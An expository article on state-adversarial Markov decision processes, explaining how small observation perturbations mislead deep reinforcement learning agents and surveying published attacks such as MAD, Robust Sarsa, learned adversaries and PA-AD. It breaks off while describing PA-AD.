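# State-adversarial Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning that withstands small errors in its observations

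## How learned agents act on observations, and how small errors mislead them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions using only the agent's observations, such as screen pixels or GPS readings. These observations can be wrong, because sensors have errors and an attacker may tamper with their data. An agent that performs well on correct observations can fail badly on ones with errors too small for a person to notice. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this problem mathematically as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary alters what the agent observes but not the world itself.

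### States, policies and values

The SA-MDP extends the Markov decision process, an older model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier, so the state must include any past information that affects what happens next. A single screen of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed their game-playing network the last four screens together.

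The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. A stochastic policy gives a probability π(a | s) for each action a in state s, and the agent draws its action according to those probabilities.

Rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent has to care about the future, though usually somewhat less than about the present. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now, and one point per step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy:

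$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \mid s \,\right]$$

The related Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected total when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. Both satisfy the Bellman equation, which means each equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. A learning program can therefore correct its estimates after every step, without waiting for the end of the game.

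### Three learning algorithms

DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, is a neural network trained to estimate Q-values. It has one output for each possible action (between 4 and 18 in the seven Atari games they tried), and the agent takes the action with the highest output. DQN therefore handles only discrete actions, such as the buttons and directions of a joystick.

A robot arm has no such short list of actions. Even three settings for each of seven joints would give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and three settings are far too coarse for fine control. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) used that example to motivate DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which handles continuous actions with two networks. The actor outputs the action itself, for instance a torque for every joint. The critic estimates the Q-value of that action,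 and training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises this estimate.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has a stochastic actor and normally a critic that estimates the value of states. PPO makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the critic's estimate, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round of updates. PPO handles both continuous and discrete actions, and its first tests covered simulated robots and 49 Atari games.

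After training, DDPG and PPO choose actions using only the actor, not the critic. An error in the observation can therefore do harm only by changing the actor's output, which is why most of the defences concentrate on the actor. DQN chooses the action with the highest estimated Q-value, so an error can change its action by changing those estimates.

### A false observation and a changed world

Textbook descriptions of these algorithms often use "state" and "observation" interchangeably. Zhang and colleagues separate them with the example of a car that finds its position by GPS and plans a route past a wall. Suppose the receiver places the car a metre to the left of where it is. The policy chooses a turn that would be safe from the reported position, but the car turns from its true position and hits the wall. The car's next true position depends on its previous true position and the action,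 so the false reading affects it only through the action.

Likewise, altering the pixels that reach an agent playing a video game does not move the ball inside the simulator. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, instead changed the environment itself by placing extra onions or dishes in the kitchen of a cooking game before play began. Their agents observed the kitchen correctly but were unfamiliar with its arrangement, unlike the car, which receives a wrong picture of a familiar road.

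An adversary who could report anything at all would make the problem hopeless, since the observations would carry no information. Researchers therefore restrict the adversary to a perturbation set B(s), the observations it may show when the true state is s. The usual choice puts the same limit ε, the budget, on every coordinate:

$$B(s) = \{\, \hat{s} : |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every coordinate } i \,\}$$

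An ordinary 8-bit image stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, one step of brightness is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 1/255 lets the adversary make each pixel one step brighter or darker, a change nobody would see. The budget limits each pixel separately, so the adversary may shift all 28,224 numbers in DQN's input (four screens of 84 × 84 pixels) at once, each in its own direction. For a robot whose observations mix metres with metres per second, a single budget ε makes sense only after the readings are rescaled to comparable ranges.

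### Why a tiny change can alter the action

The number of coordinates matters a great deal, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a short calculation. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, and add a small change η to the input. The output moves by w·η. The adversary raises an input by ε wherever its weight is positive and lowers it by ε wherever the weight is negative, so that every term pushes the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by

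$$\varepsilon \, m \, n$$

Each input moves by only ε, but the change in the weighted sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. With DQN's 28,224 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, the sum changes by about 1.1, although each pixel contributes only 0.00004. If the errors have the same size but random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only about 0.007, smaller by a factor of √n, here 168. An agent can therefore tolerate a noisy sensor and still fail when the errors line up with its weights.

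Small errors do more harm when the agent chooses among discrete actions. If a DQN agent rates "up" and "down" almost equally, a slight change in either estimate can reverse its choice. Continuous actions, such as a torque or steering angle, don't flip this way, but they shift by as much as the network's output does.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the calculation explains the behaviour of whole networks, since common network designs behave almost linearly over wide stretches of their input. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) went against this explanation, because networks were less linear along the direction of an attack than along a random direction. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the vulnerability to crowding. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features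 overlap, and an attacker can slightly change many irrelevant features so that each has a small effect on the relevant one. When they raised or lowered the crowding in small artificial networks, vulnerability rose or fell with it, but they had no way to vary the crowding in a real network.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why small errors mislead networks. For images made of 3,072 numbers, it found that the inputs a standard classifier confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of that class spread over roughly 20. The confidently classified inputs fill nearly the whole space, so any image is close to one that the network would confidently call a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified inputs spread over fewer dimensions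 tended to be more robust. This evidence comes from image classifiers and toy models, not from agents, and researchers have not settled on one explanation. Defences for agents can partly do without one, because a training method can measure how much a small error changes the output and penalise that change whatever its cause.

Small errors can also mislead an agent that has no neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a table to compute the exact best policy for a small grid of squares. An adversary that could misreport the agent's square as a neighbouring one made it walk into a trap repeatedly. Like the car beside the wall, this agent acted sensibly on what it observed, but its policy left no margin for error.

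### The Atari attacks of 2017

Three groups showed in early 2017 that game-playing agents have the same weakness as image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four Atari games with DQN, TRPO (the predecessor of PPO) and A3C, an actor-critic method. They altered every frame before it reached the network, using the signs of the network's gradient much as in the calculation above. A change of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more.

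That is a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the frame as an 8-bit image would erase the attack. The result shows that the networks are fragile, but an attacker would need access to the numbers that enter the network, and holding something up to a camera would not work. Knowing the network itself was less essential, because changes computed on a separately trained agent still lowered scores, though by less. In most games, this was true even when the two agents had learned by different algorithms.

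Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared crafted changes with random noise, using an A3C agent that played Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent's play, and it took 0.05 to ruin it, while crafted changes succeeded at far lower levels. They also mapped the agent's choices around a single frame and found regions of different actions packed close together. This result covers only one frame of one game, but it is consistent with the idea that a tiny change in the observation can switch the agent's action.

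Timing also matters for agents, unlike for classifiers. A misread frame does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle. Kos and Song altered frames only when the agent's own value estimate was high, which meant that a point was near. This altered about 120 frames per game and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per game. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. On five games, with each pixel changed by at most 0.007, attacking a quarter of the steps did as much harm on average as attacking all of them.

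False frames could steer agents as well as hinder them. Lin and colleagues planned sequences of false frames that led agents to a situation the attacker had chosen, up to 40 steps ahead. The attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. The other two games have several enemies that move randomly, which made the future harder for the attacker to predict.

Huang et al. and Lin et al. both found DQN agents more fragile than A3C agents in most games. They disagreed about Pong, where they also used different attacks, so the ranking of algorithms may depend partly on the attack.

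### Other kinds of robustness

"Robust" has several meanings in reinforcement learning, and four neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with robustness to observation errors. In a robust Markov decision process, the dynamics are uncertain, but the agent still observes its true state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the ordinary model requires exact transition probabilities, while the robust model requires only a set that contains them, and a policy has to do well under the worst member of that set. This model suits a car with an unknown load or worn brakes.

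Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent against an opponent that pushes on the simulated body, for example on the foot of a hopping robot. The pushes represent errors in the simulator, and they physically move the robot. Gleave and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, study opponents that share an environment with the victim and mislead it through their own behaviour. This behaviour changes what the victim observes, but the observations remain accurate.

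The standard model closest to a state-adversarial Markov decision process is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s receives an observation o with a fixed probability p(o | s). A GPS receiver with the same spread of errors every day fits this model. An agent can learn that spread and allow for it, for instance by combining readings. Zhang and colleagues point out that fixed probabilities cannot describe a worst case. The most damaging false reading depends on the agent's policy, so it can change when the policy changes. If the adversary instead commits to one rule for altering observations, the agent faces an ordinary partially observable problem.

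## The decision process with an adversary between the world and the agent

To the states S, actions A, rewards R, transition probabilities p and discount factor γ of an ordinary Markov decision process, Zhang and colleagues add the perturbation set B. A state-adversarial Markov decision process therefore has six parts:

$$(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$$

The adversary is a function ν (the Greek letter nu). It takes the true state s and returns an observation ν(s), which must belong to B(s). One step runs as follows:

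1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary reads s and shows the agent ν(s).
3. The agent draws an action a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
4. The world moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′).

As with the misled car, the false observation affects only the choice of action. The observation ν(s) must be in S so that the policy, which is defined on S, always gives an action for it.

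*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists four points of attack: the state of the world, the observation, the action on its way to the world, and the reward on its way back. An SA-MDP allows an attack only on the observation. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this affects which defences can work. In a robust Markov decision process, the disturbance follows the agent's action, so a policy that acts alike in similar states has no guarantee of doing well. In an SA-MDP, the disturbance comes before the decision and can do harm only by changing the action the policy chooses, so it matters a great deal how much the policy's actions change when the observation changes slightly.

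Researchers still use the six-part definition. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), for example, uses it with a budget ε that limits either the change in each coordinate separately or the straight-line distance from s.

### Assumptions about the adversary

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary is deterministic, stationary and memoryless (Markovian). The same true state therefore always produces the same false observation, whatever happened before and however long the agent has been running. Many published attacks work this way. They compute the change from the current frame and the weights of the agent's network, which are fixed after training, so identical frames get identical changes. An attack that alters every tenth frame, which Kos and Song tried, does not fit this assumption because it also depends on the frame count.

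The adversary also knows the agent's policy and can choose ν based on it. If the policy is stochastic, the adversary knows the action probabilities but has to choose the observation before the agent draws its action.

### The value of a policy under attack

Suppose first that both the policy π and the adversary ν are fixed. Write Ṽ for a value under attack and π∘ν for the policy π when it acts on the observations that ν supplies. The Bellman equation becomes

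$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s') \big]$$

The Bellman equation for a fixed policy and a fixed adversary differs from the ordinary one only in its action probabilities, which are those for ν(s), the state the adversary shows the agent, instead of the true state s. The proof (Theorem 1 of the paper) combines the policy and the adversary into a single rule that assigns action probabilities to each true state. That rule is an ordinary policy in an ordinary decision process, so the standard theory applies.

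The worst case requires a search over adversaries. For a fixed policy π, the optimal adversary ν* is the one that makes the value as low as B allows. Its values satisfy

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s') \big]$$

In each state, the adversary picks the permitted observation with the worst consequences for the agent. These consequences include discounted future rewards, so the adversary may let the agent collect a reward now if the same action leads to low rewards later.

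The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, but repeated substitution solves it. Each round puts the current guess into the right-hand side and takes the result as the next guess. Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution from any starting point.

### Why the worst adversary is easy to define

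The proof of Theorem 2 rests on a result that later attacks also use, Lemma 1. It looks at the process from the adversary's side. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is just another part of the adversary's surroundings: it reacts to what it observes with known probabilities, as the world reacts to actions. The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own, with these parts:

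- The states are the true states s, which the adversary can see.
- An action is a choice of observation ŝ to show the agent.
- The probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum, over the agent's actions, of π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).
- The reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. Several of the agent's actions may lead from s to the same s′, so the lemma uses their average reward, weighted by how probable each action is.
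- An observation outside B(s) brings a large negative reward C.

The penalty C is a technical device that lets the adversary's process have the same list of actions in every state while ensuring that the best choice is always a permitted one. If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any C below −100 is enough, because an adversary that stays within B(s) can lose at most 100 in total.

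Every ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every state. Applied to the adversary's process, this means that a single deterministic, memoryless adversary ν does the most possible damage from every starting state. Assuming that the adversary is deterministic and memoryless therefore does not weaken it, provided that the agent has no memory.

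Zhang and colleagues used this construction in 2021 to find the adversary that trapped the agent on the small grid. Their adversary earned +1 whenever the agent hit a trap and −1 when it reached the target, and they computed its policy with a standard method for solving decision processes. McMahan and colleagues extended the idea to all four points of attack by splitting each time step into four smaller ones, one for each point. They showed that the attacker's problem is still an ordinary decision process. When the number of possible rewards is finite, the size of this process grows only polynomially with the size of the original, so an attacker who knows the world and the policy can compute an optimal attack efficiently.

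### Computing the worst case

For a world small enough to list, the equation with the minimum leads directly to an algorithm that evaluates a policy:

1. Set the estimated value V(s) of every state to zero.
2. Take a state s. For each observation ŝ in B(s), compute the expected reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, using the action probabilities π(a | ŝ).
3. Replace V(s) with the smallest of these results.
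4. Do the same for every other state, and note the largest change in any estimate.
5. Repeat the sweep until the largest change is below a chosen threshold.

With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 100 falls below 0.01 after at most 917 sweeps. At this discount factor, the remaining error can be up to 99 times the last change, so stopping once the change falls below 0.01 guarantees the values only to within about one point.

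The algorithm evaluates a policy but does not improve it. It also has to try every allowed observation, which is impossible for images. If each of the 28,224 numbers in DQN's input can rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, the number of allowed observations has more than 13,000 digits.

### A world with three states

Zhang and colleagues use a tiny world to show how far the adversarial problem departs from the ordinary one. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. A1 means "stay". A2 means "move on", from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns one point for moving on from S1 and one point for staying in S2 or in S3. The other three combinations earn nothing. (The paper's appendix prints a slightly different list of transitions, but this version reproduces the values given there.)

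When the agent observes the true state, the best policy is to move on from S1 and stay in S2 or S3. This policy earns one point at every step, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 100 from any state.

If the adversary can report any of the three states regardless of the true one, the value falls from 100 to 0 in every state. The adversary reports S1 as S2, so the agent stays in S1 and earns nothing. It reports S2 and S3 as S1, so the agent moves on from both, also earning nothing, and ends up stuck in S1. The evaluation algorithm confirms this in one sweep. Its initial estimates of zero never change because, in each state, at least one allowed observation leads to the wrong action and a result of zero.

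An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a fair coin does much better, and the adversary has no influence on it. The agent picks the right action half the time in every state, so it earns half a point per step on average, which gives it a value of 50.

Two deterministic policies also ignore the observation. An agent that always stays earns nothing from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3. An agent that always moves on goes round the circle and earns one point every three steps, when it leaves S1. From S1 this is worth

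$$1 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^6 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^3} \approx 33.67$$

From S3 the first point arrives one step later, so the value is γ × 33.67 ≈ 33.33. From S2 it arrives two steps later, which gives 33.00.

With two actions and three states, there are eight deterministic policies. Two of them always take the same action. The other six stay for at least one observation and move on for at least one other, so the adversary can trigger either action in any state, and it always triggers the one that earns nothing. All six are therefore worth 0 in every state, including the policy that was best without an adversary.

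| Policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, true observations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

### Randomness can help, and no policy need be best everywhere

In an ordinary decision process an agent never needs to randomise, because for any stochastic policy some deterministic policy does at least as well in every state. The three-state world shows that this fails under attack. Coin-tossing beats all six deterministic policies that treat the states differently, by 50 to 0, and it also beats "always move on" in every state. "Always stay" does better than coin-tossing from S2 and S3 but worse from S1. So no deterministic policy does at least as well as coin-tossing in every state, which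 is Theorem 3.

Randomness had already proved useful in problems with hidden states and no adversary. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a world of two states that look identical to the agent. Each state has a different right action, which gives a reward of R and leads to the other state. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action receives R at most once and then −R at every step, while an agent that chooses by tossing a coin receives zero on average. The gap between them grows with R, so it can be arbitrarily large.

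Theorem 4 is more troublesome because it shows that there may be no optimal policy among those that depend only on the current observation. A policy is optimal in the usual sense if no other policy beats it in any state. In the three-state world, an optimal policy of this kind would have to match "always stay" by earning 100 from S2 and S3, which requires a point at every step. In S2 the agent earns a point only by staying, and the adversary may show it any of the three observations there, so the policy must stay with certainty whatever it observes. The policy is therefore "always stay". But that earns nothing from S1, where coin-tossing earns 50, so it is not optimal.

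Coin-tossing is not even a particularly good compromise. An adversary that can report any state can also report the same one for ever, so a policy that treats the states differently never does better under attack than one that stays with a single fixed probability p. It is enough to compare values of p. The Bellman equation shows how the values change as p rises:

| Probability of staying | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
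|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that stays 90 per cent of the time does better in every state than one that decides by coin toss. Staying more often than that raises the values of S2 and S3 but lowers the value of S1.

The adversary has no such conflict, because it sees the true state and can choose a separate observation to show in each one. The agent may receive the same observation in S1 and S2, and it must then respond the same way in both. This is why Lemma 1 can guarantee that a worst adversary exists, while no similar result holds for a best agent.

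The example is extreme because the adversary may report any state. With a smaller perturbation set, the conflict may be mild or absent, and later work proved that a policy best in every state exists under a consistency assumption, roughly that the allowed errors never change which action is right. An experiment by McMahan and colleagues also shows that an agent can be robust without giving up reward. Their agent had 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid with lava in some squares, and the attacker could interfere only in two unguarded corner regions. The best ordinary route earned 3 points without an attack, but it passed through one of these regions, where false observations sent the agent into the lava and brought its total to −100. A different route passed between the two regions and earned 3 points whatever the attacker did.

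### Judging a policy by where it starts

Theorem 4 rules out a policy that is best from every state, but most tasks don't require one. A robot that always begins at its charging station needs a policy that is good from there. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, use this idea for teams in which each agent has its own adversary. They take the value of each state under the worst adversary, weight it by the probability that the task starts there, and look for the policy with the highest total:

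$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s_0)$$

With finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that maximizes the weighted total of the state values. The total varies continuously with the policy's action probabilities, which form a closed and bounded set, so it reaches a maximum. The usual definition of an optimal policy fails because it requires one policy to maximize the value of every state, whereas this definition requires it to maximize only their weighted total.

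The best memoryless policy depends on how the starting states are weighted. If the three-state task always starts in S1, the best policy stays about 90 per cent of the time and has a value of 60.7. If all three starts are equally likely, the best policy is "always stay", which has an average value of 66.7 but earns nothing in a third of the cases, so it would not suit a designer who also cares about the worst start.

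In 1994, Singh and colleagues considered weighting by the starting observation but objected that it gives the start too much importance in a task that never ends. They preferred the long-run average reward per step, which works well if, as they assumed, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy. This assumption fails in the three-state world. For any p below 1, the agent visits the three states equally often and earns (1 + p)/3 points per step, so it earns more by staying more often. But if it always stays and starts in S1, it never leaves and earns nothing. From S1, there is therefore no best memoryless policy under this measure either, because policies can get arbitrarily close to two-thirds of a point per step but never reach it.

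### What memory changes

Theorems 3 and 4 concern agents that act on the current observation alone. Suppose instead that the agent in the three-state world knows it starts in S1 and can remember whether it has already acted. It can then move on once and stay for ever, whatever it observes. This policy earns a point at every step and has a value of 100, compared with 60.7 for the best memoryless policy. The adversary cannot reduce this value, because in this world the starting state and the agent's actions determine the agent's state.

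An agent that does not know where it starts can still do well if it sees its rewards. It starts by staying once. If it earns a point, it is in S2 or S3, and it keeps staying. If it earns nothing, it is in S1, so it moves on and then stays for good. This policy earns 100 from S2 and S3 but 99 from S1, where moving on at once would have earned 100. Memory cannot help with the first action, because the agent has no past yet, but not knowing its starting state now loses it at most one point. However, many agents receive no reward signal once they are in use, and few worlds are as predictable as this one.

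McMahan and colleagues note that the best defence against false observations generally depends on the agent's history, and that the best attack must then depend on it too, which makes the analysis harder. They also proved that finding a defence even close to the best is NP-hard, even if neither side may use memory. This means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The attacker's task is much easier than the defender's because, given a fixed policy, the attacker solves an ordinary decision process, while the defender has to choose a policy without knowing the true state and account for every possible attack.

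NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and does not prevent useful solutions in others. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) introduced the first algorithm that computes approximate equilibria when both the agent and the adversary may use the past. In an approximate equilibrium, neither side can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The paper also argues that memory can help even when the world is unpredictable, because an adversary that keeps distorting observations may leave a pattern that an agent can detect and exploit by remembering the sequence.

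## How the worst perturbation is found in practice

Researchers can compute the exact worst case only when the environment has few enough states to list. For a trained robot or game-playing agent, they instead run an attack, a procedure that searches the perturbation set for harmful observations, and record the reward the agent still earns. The search may miss the optimal adversary, so the measured reward is only an upper limit on the worst-case reward, and a weak attack makes a fragile agent look robust. Attacks are still the only evidence of robustness unless someone can prove a limit on how much reward perturbations can take away from the particular network.

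In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked the observations of a PPO agent that controlled Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The agent earned about 4,620 points per episode on true observations. Three attacks each left it with more than 4,460, so it seemed highly robust. A fourth attack, limited to perturbations of the same size, cut its reward to 914.

The table shows how far the measured reward of standard PPO agents fell as attacks improved. The tasks are simulated robots with one leg (Hopper), two legs (Walker2d and HalfCheetah) or four (Ant), which earn reward mainly by moving forward. Their observations contain 11 to 111 numbers, and the budgets range from 0.05 to 0.15 after rescaling. Zhang and colleagues published all rows but the last in 2021. The last row comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which used the same tasks and budgets.

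| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3167 | 4472 | 7117 | 5687 |
| Random noise | 2101 | 3007 | 5486 | 5261 |
| Agent's own critic | 1464 | 3424 | 5761 | 4934 |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | 1410 | 2869 | 1836 | 1759 |
| Robust Sarsa (RS) | 794 | 1336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2580 |

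### Random noise and the agent's own critic

Random noise within the budget requires no knowledge of the agent. It is a reasonable model of a noisy sensor but a poor way to search for the worst case, because most of its effects cancel. Under random noise, the Ant agent kept over 90 per cent of its reward.

In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues used the agent's critic as a guide. Their attack starts from the true state s⁰ and improves the false observation in small steps of size η:

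$$s^{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{B(s^0)}\!\left[\, s^k - \eta\, \nabla_{s^k} Q\big(s^0, \pi(s^k)\big) \right]$$

Each step computes the action π(sᵏ) that the policy would choose given the current false observation sᵏ, estimates that action's value in the true state, and shifts the observation in the direction that lowers this value. If the shifted observation falls outside the perturbation set, the projection proj moves it back in. The attacker needs the gradients of both the actor and the critic.

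The Q-value must be evaluated at the true state s⁰, because the action takes effect there. The 2018 version instead used Q(sᵏ, π(sᵏ)), the action's value in the false state. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected formula more successful.

An attacker wants the false observation ŝ that most lowers the value of acting on ŝ in the true state. PPO's critic estimates only V, the value of a state, and minimizing V(ŝ) is the wrong objective because V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in ŝ. If a car receives a false report that it is beside a wall, V(ŝ) is low, but the car may steer away and lose little. A false report of open road can cause a crash even though V(ŝ) is high.

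In the three-state world, every state is worth 100 under the best ordinary policy, so an adversary cannot use V to choose between false reports. The Q-values show that reporting S1 as S2 is harmful, because the agent then stays in S1, and that action has a Q-value of 0.99 × 100 = 99 instead of 100.

In their 2020 tests on PPO, Zhang and colleagues had to run the critic attack on V because PPO does not learn a Q-function. A simulated humanoid averaged slightly more reward under this attack than without it, though the difference was well within the spread between episodes. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the attack did less damage than random noise. Even where a Q-network exists, it may be badly trained or change erratically between neighbouring inputs, so that its gradient does not point toward a harmful perturbation. The attack then fails because of the critic, and its failure is not evidence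 that the agent is robust.

### Two attacks that need no critic from the agent

Zhang and colleagues proposed two replacements. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) ignores values and looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most. PPO usually draws continuous actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a covariance Σ that describes the spread. MAD maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the actions for s and those for ŝ. With a fixed spread this amounts to

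$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)$$

A shift in the mean action counts for more where the policy's actions normally vary little. The attacker needs access to the actor and its gradients. Plain gradient search can't start at the true state, because the difference between the policy's action distributions at the true and perturbed states is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient steps.

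The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the largest change in the agent's action, which may not be the most harmful one. For example, making a car brake much harder than necessary changes its action a great deal but may delay it only slightly. MAD reduced the 2020 Walker2d agent's reward by about 3 per cent.

Robust Sarsa (RS), the attack that removed 80 per cent, uses values again but trains its own critic. Sarsa is a standard method for learning the Q-values of a fixed policy from recorded states, actions and rewards. The attacker runs the agent, records what happens, and trains a network to minimise

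$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i', a_i') - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum measures how far the estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. The second penalises estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this term, the estimates can have narrow dips that don't reflect a real loss of reward, and the search would follow the gradient into them. The trained critic replaces the agent's own critic in the step-by-step search above.

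The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack requires access to the actor's gradients and observation of the agent as it acts. Its strength depends on settings such as the weight λ, so Zhang and colleagues trained 30 critics with different settings for each agent and reported the lowest reward from the resulting attacks.

Another limitation of RS is that its critic estimates an action's value assuming the agent then continues undisturbed, so RS chooses each perturbation as if it were the last. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic. In their example of an agent near a trap, a myopic attack only prevents the best next action, while an attack that plans ahead can lead the agent into the trap.

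### An adversary that learns by trial and error

Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process in which the agent is part of its world, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train an attacker. Zhang and colleagues did this with PPO in 2021. One step of training works as follows:

1. The adversary's network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the perturbation set and passes the result to the agent.
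3. The agent acts on it and earns a reward r.
4. The adversary receives −r. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates its network.

The adversary needs the true state, the agent's rewards and a great many trial runs, but not the agent's gradients, weights or critic.

Because this adversary learns from total reward, it can plan ahead. Under the RS attack, the Ant robot made no progress and earned a reward of 268. The learned adversary made it move backwards, reducing its reward to −872, and also made HalfCheetah move backwards. Moving backwards takes a long series of coordinated wrong actions, which an attack that chooses each false observation in isolation is unlikely to produce.

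Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attack because training may not find the worst-case adversary defined by the theory. They trained between 100 and 200 adversaries against each agent, with different settings, and kept the strongest. Even so, RS was more damaging than the learned adversary against an undefended Walker2d agent with memory, reducing its reward to 1,259, compared with 1,523 under the learned adversary. They therefore judged each agent by its lowest reward under six kinds of attack. Because results also vary by chance between training runs, they trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness.

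The learned adversary works poorly on images because it has to learn a separate change for every pixel. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Atari agents, it hardly lowered the scores. For example, a DQN agent that won Pong by 21 points without the attack still won by 20 under it.

### Choosing the change in the policy first

An agent that plays an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so however many pixels the attacker alters, the real choice is among 18 outcomes. Sun and colleagues built their attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), on this observation. It divides the work between two parts:

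- The director, which learns by reinforcement learning, decides how the agent's policy should change in the current state.
- The "actor", which has nothing to do with the agent's actor network, searches the perturbation set for the observation that changes the policy most in that direction.

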